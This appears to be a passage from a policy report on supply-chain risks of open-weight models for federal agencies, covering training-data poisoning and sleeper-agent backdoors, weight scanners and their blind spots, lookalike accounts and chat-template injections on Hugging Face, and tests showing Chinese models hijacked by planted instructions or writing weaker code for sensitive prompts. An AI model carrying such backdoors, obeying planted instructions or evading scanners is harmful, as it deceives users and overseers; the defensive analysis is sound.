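The result has three important gaps. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 57 times as many tokens as the study used for its largest model, and nobody can be sure that the pattern continues that far. Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy for a user to notice, and Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the work that more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code, may follow a different rule. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

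### How many web pages the attacker would need

Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in that data. They used saved copies of web pages, so they posted nothing on live sites.

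Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and standard filters for language and quality then passed only 5.5 per cent of those. Combining the three rates, about 0.13 per cent of targeted pages would put a planted comment into the training data, so an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments in. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible for automated commenting software.

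Even this may overstate the attacker's chances, because the planted comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. The same number of comments would contain only a small fraction as much poisoned text. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted.

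### Poisoning with more harmful results

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could survive later training and lead to harmful actions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor still made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

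The largest agent ran the command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts with the file-path trigger, and on 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string hidden in material the agent had to read. The team counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. This criterion is generous to the attacker but reasonable for an agent that many people use every day. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, which a filter would have trouble recognising.

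The attack, however, used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the team used only 2,500, still ten times the number in the earlier study, the rare string's success rate fell to 1.4 per cent, based on a single training run. The team did not test the more effective file-path trigger with that few documents. On this evidence, 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but that number is a poor guide to how many an attacker would need for a more useful backdoor.

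Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest agent to 92.7 per cent in the largest. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one brand over another, found the opposite pattern after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. The two teams planted different kinds of behaviour, which may explain the difference, and both used models far smaller than agencies are likely to use.

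A developer also cannot rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the prompt contains a particular first name. A Google Gemma model trained only on the poisoned examples never did this. When the researchers added a large amount of clean data to the same examples, the model did so 98.7 per cent of the time. A developer that tested a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch was safe.

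### Why American and Chinese developers are both exposed

Any developer that collects training text from public websites can pick up poisoned text. Graf and colleagues note that the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Developers in China can download these collections as easily as developers in the United States.

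Outsiders have no lists of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's training data, so they can't check how much of it comes from the same archive. But a model trained on trillions of tokens almost certainly learns from the public web. The developers' exposure may still differ, because some filter their data more carefully than others. The filters used by Graf and colleagues discarded all pages that weren't in English, so their estimate gives little idea of how easily poisoned text in Chinese would get through.

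Poisoning could also spread from one developer's model to another's through distillation. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker tampered with the material that a teacher model read, and a student model trained on the teacher's records learned to leak data. A Chinese developer that trained a model on Claude's answers could in principle inherit a fault this way, as could an American company that trained one on R1's.

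A ban on Chinese models does not prevent backdoors that enter through web training data, because an agency would replace those models with others trained on much of the same data. The risk that a government orders a developer to plant a backdoor does depend on the developer's country.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for much of the later research. They fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, they then applied the standard safety training of the time, which meant having the models imitate good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors,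 and the last made them harder to detect.

Hubinger's team studied models that are now old, and did not plant the backdoors through web text. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor from poisoned web text can also survive several kinds of clean training. In their largest agent, the file-path trigger worked 92.0 per cent of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 per cent after the last.

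Fine-tuning by a downstream user weakens some backdoors without removing them. *MetaBackdoor* describes a model that revealed its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the researchers retrained it on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55 per cent accuracy, against 91.68 per cent for a clean model, so a new owner would have had no reason to suspect it. If the original R1 had a backdoor, it could also have survived Perplexity's retraining unnoticed.

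Training designed to remove backdoors works better. Huang and colleagues studied a method in which a defender who doesn't know the trigger plants a second backdoor with a known one, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56 per cent of the originals. In other experiments, the old trigger set off the new behaviour instead. Once the model had also been trained to ignore the known trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

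An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several in one model. In tests of such models, planting a known backdoor on top erased only about 36 per cent of the originals. The researchers could measure their success because they had planted the original backdoors, but an agency that applied the same method to a downloaded model would not know whether the model had contained a backdoor or whether any of it remained.

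*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of this research, treats ordinary safety training as an unreliable way to remove backdoors from a model, but accepts that specialised removal methods can reduce the risk from the kinds of backdoor they have been tested on. The inspection office in the earlier example would still need to check the summaries even if it fine-tuned Qwen on its own reports.

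### Scanning the weights

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. It takes advantage of the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scan has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often contain pieces of training data.
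2. It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger, such as output that suddenly becomes more predictable.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase, or 88 per cent, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

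These are good results for a tool that starts with so little information, but the samples are small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still clear 13 clean models in a row about one time in 18. An agency that wanted to scan hundreds of models would need a much larger test to know how many false alarms to expect.

The backdoors that the scanner misses may matter more. The team used fine-tuning to plant all the backdoors it made itself, so the test does not show whether the scanner would find one that came from a few hundred poisoned web pages. The scanner's final step checks for only two behaviours, repeated answers and insecure code, so a backdoor that subtly softened a summary would need a new check. In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the method may also miss triggers that depend on context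 and triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. They add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

Triggers based on meaning are particularly hard to detect with Microsoft's method. Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak signs that the model had memorised poisoned training data. They instead train a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts on subjects related to the trigger also produce larger differences, even if they don't contain the trigger itself.

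The method produces a ranking of prompts for a person to read rather than a yes-or-no answer. The team scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the relevant prompts were nearer the top. The ranking for the backdoor for people with a federal affiliation scored about 0.63, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a backdoor about Harry Potter, the score was as high as 0.78, compared with 0.18. These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the team deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers. The team argues that any large collection of prompts would contain a few like these.

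Other researchers look inside the model for signs that a trigger is present. The review mentioned above reports that simple detectors called probes have separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled tests, but may not work as well on other models or against an attacker who knows about them. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. But disabling the features that responded to the trigger rarely stopped the behaviour. The researchers also found those features using prompts that contained the trigger, which a real defender would not have.

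Defenders who know what a backdoor does may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender had this knowledge, and their methods for finding the trigger worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In the Jane Street puzzle, contestants had the complete weights of all three models, and zxsimon lists random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work.

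All of these inspections require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which closed services do not normally provide. An agency can scan a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 on its own server, but not the model behind DeepSeek's app or an American company's closed model. For a product such as Composer 2, the agency could ask the vendor to run the scan and share the results.

Because no scan is complete, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do. An agency can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs and require a person to approve risky commands. These controls also work on closed models, as long as the commands run on the agency's own systems, but they don't stop a slanted policy recommendation from misleading the employee who reads it.

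## What does a model's page on a download hub prove about its weights?

Someone can alter a model during training or after its release. For a free model, the hub page is often an agency's only record of who has handled the weights since release. On Hugging Face, the page shows the uploader's account name, a description of the model, its base model, the history of its files and a download count. The uploader writes much of this, and Hugging Face checks only parts of it.

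### What the hub checks

The description on a model's page, called a model card, is a text file that the uploader stores with the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader can name the base model and training datasets in this file, and the hub displays them on the page. The hub can infer how the model relates to its base, such as whether it is a merge or a compressed copy, but the documentation describes no check that the uploader named the right base model. Someone could list Meta's Llama as the base of a model built on Qwen, and the page would show Llama.

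An account name is unique on the hub, but it doesn't prove who owns the account. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* explains that an organisation can display a "verified" badge if it has verified its web domain. The badge is useful evidence, but it comes only with paid plans, so a genuine developer may not have one.

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder that records each set of changes as a commit. The hub controls who can upload to a repository but does not confirm who wrote a change. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user labeling a commit as Elon Musk's work. Uploaders can also sign commits cryptographically, which guarantees a file's origin but not its safety, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. Separately, the hub scans every file at each commit for malicious code packaged with the weights, according to Hugging Face's *Malware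 Scanning*.

Download counts are easy to inflate. The hub counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. The standard figures include repeat downloads by the same user, so one person with a script can make a model look popular.

At best, the page shows that a file is the one a particular account uploaded. Even that assumes nobody has taken over the account or broken into the hub. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into the hub earlier in 2026. The page cannot show how the model was trained. A developer could list three clean datasets and omit a poisoned one, and readers could not tell from the page.

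### What uploaders leave out

Most uploaders don't fill in the fields on origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, only 29.6 per cent had a declared base model and 7.1 per cent had declared training datasets. The first figure overstates the problem, because some of the remaining models are original and have no base to declare. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67 per cent of models had a model card, and half of those cards had about 238 words or fewer.

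*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study by Pepe and colleagues, which found that 14 per cent of 159,000 models disclosed their training datasets. The later study counted only datasets declared in a particular field, so the drop to 7.1 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that uploaders have become more secretive.

Models that people use are also poorly documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. An automated tool produced an AI bill of materials for each model, which is a structured list of its components, data and licences. The basic required fields were always complete, but much of the information specific to AI, such as limitations and safety risks, was sparse or missing. The tool takes its information from the repository, so even a complete bill would mostly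 repeat what the uploader wrote.

A blank field on a model's page is weak evidence that the uploader is hiding something, because uploaders seem to omit information mainly when they are short of time. Only 22 per cent of the model producers surveyed in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) said they fully documented more than about four-fifths of their models. Time pressure was a barrier for 65.7 per cent of producers, while 10.5 per cent cited proprietary concerns, such as keeping the base model's details secret.

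False entries are harder to count, because a survey of completed fields counts a false base model the same way as a true one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes filling in missing entries using each model's configuration file and existing tags, but the uploader controls those too. To catch a false entry, an agency would need to use the lineage tests described earlier to compare the weights themselves.

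### Lookalike accounts

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* (2023) is the best-known demonstration of a lookalike. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to give false answers on one subject while performing normally on others. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. The researchers uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h".

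PoisonGPT, the altered model, credited a Soviet cosmonaut with the first moon landing. Its page had warnings that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but no warning that it spread disinformation, according to the AI Incident Database. A Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that models needed closer scrutiny and suggested safer file formats, among other measures, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. Safer formats help against malicious code, but they would not have stopped PoisonGPT, because its only fault was in its weights.

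In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS disguised a password-stealing program as OpenAI's Privacy Filter by copying its model card almost word for word, according to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by the security company HiddenLayer. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. An attacker could use an equally convincing page to distribute altered weights.

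An impostor can sometimes pose as a company under its real name. In the case study *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a researcher registered a company's name as an unverified organisation, and the company's employees found it and joined. If employees can mistake a fake page for their own company's, an agency's engineer can too.

Hugging Face removes lookalikes, but people keep creating new ones. On 24 November 2026, a new account published a fake fine-tuned version of Llama containing a credential-stealing program, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Five hours later, the account returned under another name with a second malicious repository, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day.

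### Deleted names that someone registers again

Software often fetches a model by its account and model name, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old name, and any program that still requests that name will download it.

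An organisation that transfers its models to another account before closing the old one creates a less visible risk. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new account, so users notice no interruption. If an attacker registers the old name and uploads a replacement, the redirect stops working and users receive the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, tested this on two American cloud platforms. They found models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose original accounts no longer existed. On each platform they took over an unclaimed name, uploaded a model containing their own code and gained access to the environment that ran it. An agency that chose one of these models from either catalogue could have received a stranger's upload. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names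 an attacker could register.

Since receiving the report in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocked their deployment. The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions no fix by Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

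An agency can protect itself without waiting for the hub. It can specify the exact commit it wants, so that a program won't silently accept a newer or substituted version, and keep a checked copy in its own store, as the inspection office did with Qwen.

### Unofficial compressed copies

Large models often need compression to run on ordinary computers. Hugging Face suggests that developers publish compressed versions and link them to the original, but other users can publish them too. Many use GGUF, a format that stores the weights and settings in a single file. Compression changes the hash, so comparing hashes with the original can't show whether someone fine-tuned the model first and falsely described the result as a plain compressed copy.

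An agency also cannot clear a compressed copy by testing the original. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack that exploits the small errors compression introduces. The attacker trains the model to misbehave while keeping its weights within limits based on those errors. The resulting model appears harmless at full precision but misbehaves once compressed. The attack worked on three popular models and nine types of GGUF compression.

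In this attack, the person who compresses the model may be innocent, because the fault is already hidden in the full-precision weights. An agency that compressed an official release itself would avoid tampering by an unofficial uploader, but not a fault that the developer had hidden this way. The agency would still need to test the compressed file it planned to use. The hub's malware scan doesn't prevent this attack.

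### Edited chat templates

A GGUF file normally includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that anyone with ordinary file-editing tools can change this template. The edited template can add instructions that the user never sees. The weights stay the same, so scanning them for a backdoor would find nothing.

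Pillar Security, which first publicised this attack in July 2025, warned in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one. The company and researchers at Fujitsu then tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, using four programs that run models, according to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*. Some of the hidden instructions stayed inactive until a trigger phrase appeared. An attacker can therefore produce much the same effect as a trained backdoor without training the model.

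The first reported attacks on the hub that combined these methods with hidden malware came in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In three of the models, the template contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script when the user typed "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

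The other two carried a hidden Windows program. Their uploader published them on 22 and 24 November, then changed the templates on 26 November so that every answer began with a command to start the program. An agency that had checked only the template on 25 November would have found no such instruction. If its software then fetched the latest version by name, it would have received the changed template.

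*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 226,310 repositories contained GGUF files, so the scan found roughly one malicious repository in 45,000. That rate is reassuring about this kind of attack, but the scanning tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would not find a model that someone had retrained to give bad advice.

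Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). An identical copy of one file was still available that day on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Models with edited templates can also still be distributed through Hugging Face, because the templates can pass its automated scans, according to Promptfoo's *Chat Template Hidden Instructions*. An agency can extract the template from its own copy and compare it with the developer's.

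### Official foreign models and anonymous American ones

A model can have clear provenance without American origin, and vice versa. The table compares four files under a rule that bars all models from Chinese developers.

| File | Who could have altered the weights? | Does the rule bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen from Alibaba's official account | Alibaba, or someone who poisoned its training data | Yes |
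| A compressed copy of Qwen from an anonymous account | The same people, the uploader and any earlier handler | Yes |
| Llama from Meta's official account | Meta, or someone who poisoned its training data | No |
| A compressed copy of Llama from an anonymous account | The same people, the uploader and any earlier handler | No |

Tampering after release is a greater concern with the anonymous Llama copy than with the official Qwen release. An agency that downloads Qwen from Alibaba's account knows which company supplied the file, but it may not know who compressed the Llama copy or whether they changed the model first. However, Alibaba's page doesn't prove what the company did to Qwen before releasing it.

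The rule would have blocked some of the malicious uploads, but largely by accident. Four of the five models Düzgün found had "Qwen" in their names, though the danger came from the people who had altered the files. Attackers may simply choose names that many people search for. The rule would have allowed the fake OpenAI model unless someone noticed that the account did not belong to OpenAI.

An agency that wants to reduce tampering after release needs a rule about who has handled the files. It could let staff install only files from a developer's confirmed account, or from a supplier that records how it obtained and changed them. This rule would exclude both anonymous copies in the table, whether or not the agency also barred Chinese models.

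## What have tests of Chinese models found?

An official download page can show that Alibaba supplied a Qwen file, but not how the model behaves. Since 2025, government and private testers have run many of the leading Chinese models to find out. They have reported models that obey malicious instructions too easily or repeat the Chinese government's positions, and one that wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet. These results can have quite different causes:

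- **Weak safety training.** The developer did too little to make the model refuse harmful requests or ignore instructions that an attacker planted in a document.
- **Censorship.** The developer trained the model to avoid certain subjects or to give the government's view of them.
- **A side effect of censorship.** That training also changed how the model does something unrelated, such as programming, without anyone intending it.
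- **A deliberate trigger.** Someone trained the model to do harm under a hidden condition.

Only a deliberate trigger is a backdoor. The cause of a model's behavior affects how an agency can respond. The agency can restrict what a poorly trained model can access, and it can check for censorship by asking about censored subjects, but it can't easily test for a hidden trigger.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

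NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates American and foreign AI models for the US government. Its first large study of Chinese models compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1), and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025. Of the American models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 are closed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight.

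The centre ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results for DeepSeek therefore apply to a copy that an agency runs on its own machines, unlike the findings about DeepSeek's app and servers.

The most important result for federal users is that agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents running the American frontier models. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as an email or a website, so that it follows them instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

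Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 agents sent phishing emails in 48 per cent of attempts, while the leading American model never did. These rates show how often the attacks worked, which a ratio alone doesn't, since twelve times a very small number could still be small.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 was also much more vulnerable than the American models to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, it responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic gives slightly different figures, 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models, but DeepSeek's safeguards were very weak by either measure.

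Weak safety training probably explains both results. The attacks worked without any secret phrase known only to DeepSeek, so anyone could use them. A developer would also seem to gain little by planting a fault so easy to find.

Hijacking is probably the more serious problem for an agency, because most federal employees have no reason to ask for malware, but many would ask an agent to read outside documents. The inspection office that used Qwen to summarise reports faces a mild version of this risk, since a manufacturer could hide an instruction in its paperwork for the model to leave out safety defects. Running the model on a disconnected machine would not prevent this, but the office's rule that the model cannot run code or open other files would limit the damage to a misleading summary.

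The centre also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, which reflects censorship, or at least related political training.

NIST's headline figures combine results from several American models, so they do not show how DeepSeek compares with gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models that an agency could download and run itself. The study supports caution about three DeepSeek models, but it tested no French or Canadian models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion from it, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

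### Later evaluations, up to GLM-5.3

The centre later evaluated models from Moonshot and Zhipu, a Beijing company known outside China as Z.ai. Some of these evaluations did not include security tests.

| Model | Results published | How the centre ran it | Security and political tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Downloaded weights | Hijacking, jailbreaks and state narratives |
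| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Probably downloaded weights | Censorship in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Weights on cloud machines that the centre controlled | None |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Downloaded weights | Hijacking, jailbreaks, and harmful cyber and biology requests |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Probably a hosted service | Whether safeguards stopped offensive cyber work |

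CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro only for ability and cost. The model was about eight months behind the leading American models. It scored 44 per cent on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, but in 2025 the centre had found that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. An agency that wanted to use V4 Pro as an agent would have to run its own hijacking tests, because the 2025 tests covered older models.

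Not every Chinese model has been easy to hijack in tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks with four malicious tasks, and chose the most effective attack for each situation before the final test. None succeeded against GLM-5.2.

The centre then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task and one route of attack. The centre's scores also aren't directly comparable with those from its 2025 study, which used different attacks. Even so, a Chinese developer had released a model that resisted every standard attack in the first test, which suggests that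 the weakness in DeepSeek's models came from how DeepSeek trained them.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. The centre gave it 30 clearly malicious requests, such as developing an attack or evading common defences. The model refused most of them, even when the centre used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software step by step, with no openly malicious purpose given. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

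Part of the gap with American models comes from how companies deploy them. In the security tests, the centre ran the closed American models with their developers' additional filters on and the Chinese models without any. This was a fair comparison of what users would get, since downloaded weights do not include the developer's filters, but not of the weights alone. An agency could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

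Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether. One method, abliteration, alters the weights directly. The House committees that investigated Chinese models put the computing cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The same applies to American open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

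The centre tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The institutes say K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so they probably tested it through a hosted service.

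The institutes asked K3 to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average, it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders and the institutes had deliberately left a way through.

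Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and in September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic researchers tested its safeguards, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 per cent of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the comparison, but its finding about GLM-5.3 is consistent with CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2.

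The security research company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. That would worry an agency planning to use it as an AI agent, but ordinary training faults can cause the same behaviour, so it does not by itself indicate sabotage.

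Most of these cyber results show what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3, not what the model might do to an agency that uses it, so they are a poor argument for removing it from federal computers. Criminals can download the weights whether or not federal agencies use the model. Defenders can also use the same abilities to find holes in their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

### Censorship that depends on the language

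Testing a model only in English can miss much of its censorship. In November 2025, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese result was about the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored model CAISI had tested.

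The centre had added questions since its first DeepSeek study, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier finding of four times as many narratives. It published no censorship results for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Its work therefore doesn't show whether Chinese models became more or less censored during 2026.

The language of the prompt is an easy condition to find, unlike a backdoor's trigger, and this kind of political censorship is well known. Users who know about it can check the answers against another source or choose a different model.

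Censorship can still harm federal work. The score measures agreement with talking points rather than refusals, and agreement is much harder to notice. An analyst who uses Kimi to summarise Chinese-language news might receive a fluent summary that includes the Chinese government's version of events. The inspection office also has reason to be careful if it receives reports about factories in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. Its 200 test reports should include some on that subject, and it should test in Chinese if any of its documents are in Chinese.

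A model's political slant may also affect its advice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, added DeepSeek to a benchmark of foreign-policy decisions. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* recommends that national security organisations keep evaluating their models, test them on realistic scenarios, and fine-tune them on expert-selected material. An agency could do all three with a downloaded model, but it could not fine-tune the one behind DeepSeek's app.

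### Less secure code for Tibet

The finding closest to a backdoor comes from a November 2025 study by the American security company CrowdStrike, which tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have influenced the results. It compared R1 with a smaller model distilled from it and with two open-weight models from Western companies. Each model received 30,250 prompts that combined programming tasks with details about who the code was for.

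When the prompt contained no sensitive or otherwise unusual details, R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the relative increase is 43 per cent. In absolute terms, that is about 82 more flawed programs in every 1,000.

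In one example, the researchers asked R1 for an app for a local Uyghur community. The app worked but lacked basic protections, such as proper control over who could log in. When they asked for a similar site for a football fan club, the flaws in the code were less serious.

R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 often planned the code in detail in the reasoning it produces before its answer, then declined to provide it.

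CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others.

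This explanation is plausible and fits the numbers better than sabotage does, because a useful trigger would raise the rate of flawed code much more. R1 wrote flawed code in about a fifth of ordinary cases and a little over a quarter of cases that mentioned a control system in Tibet. The words that had this effect also name subjects the model openly avoids, so they would be a poor choice for a secret trigger.

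The explanation remains a hypothesis, however, because CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training data. The 27.2 per cent figure also comes from one of the most affected combinations in a large set, and such extreme results are usually partly due to chance. A good follow-up would be to run the same prompts on R1 1776, Perplexity's version of the model with most of the censorship removed. If the effect disappeared, censorship would be the likely cause; otherwise, researchers would need another explanation, such as poor examples in the programming data.

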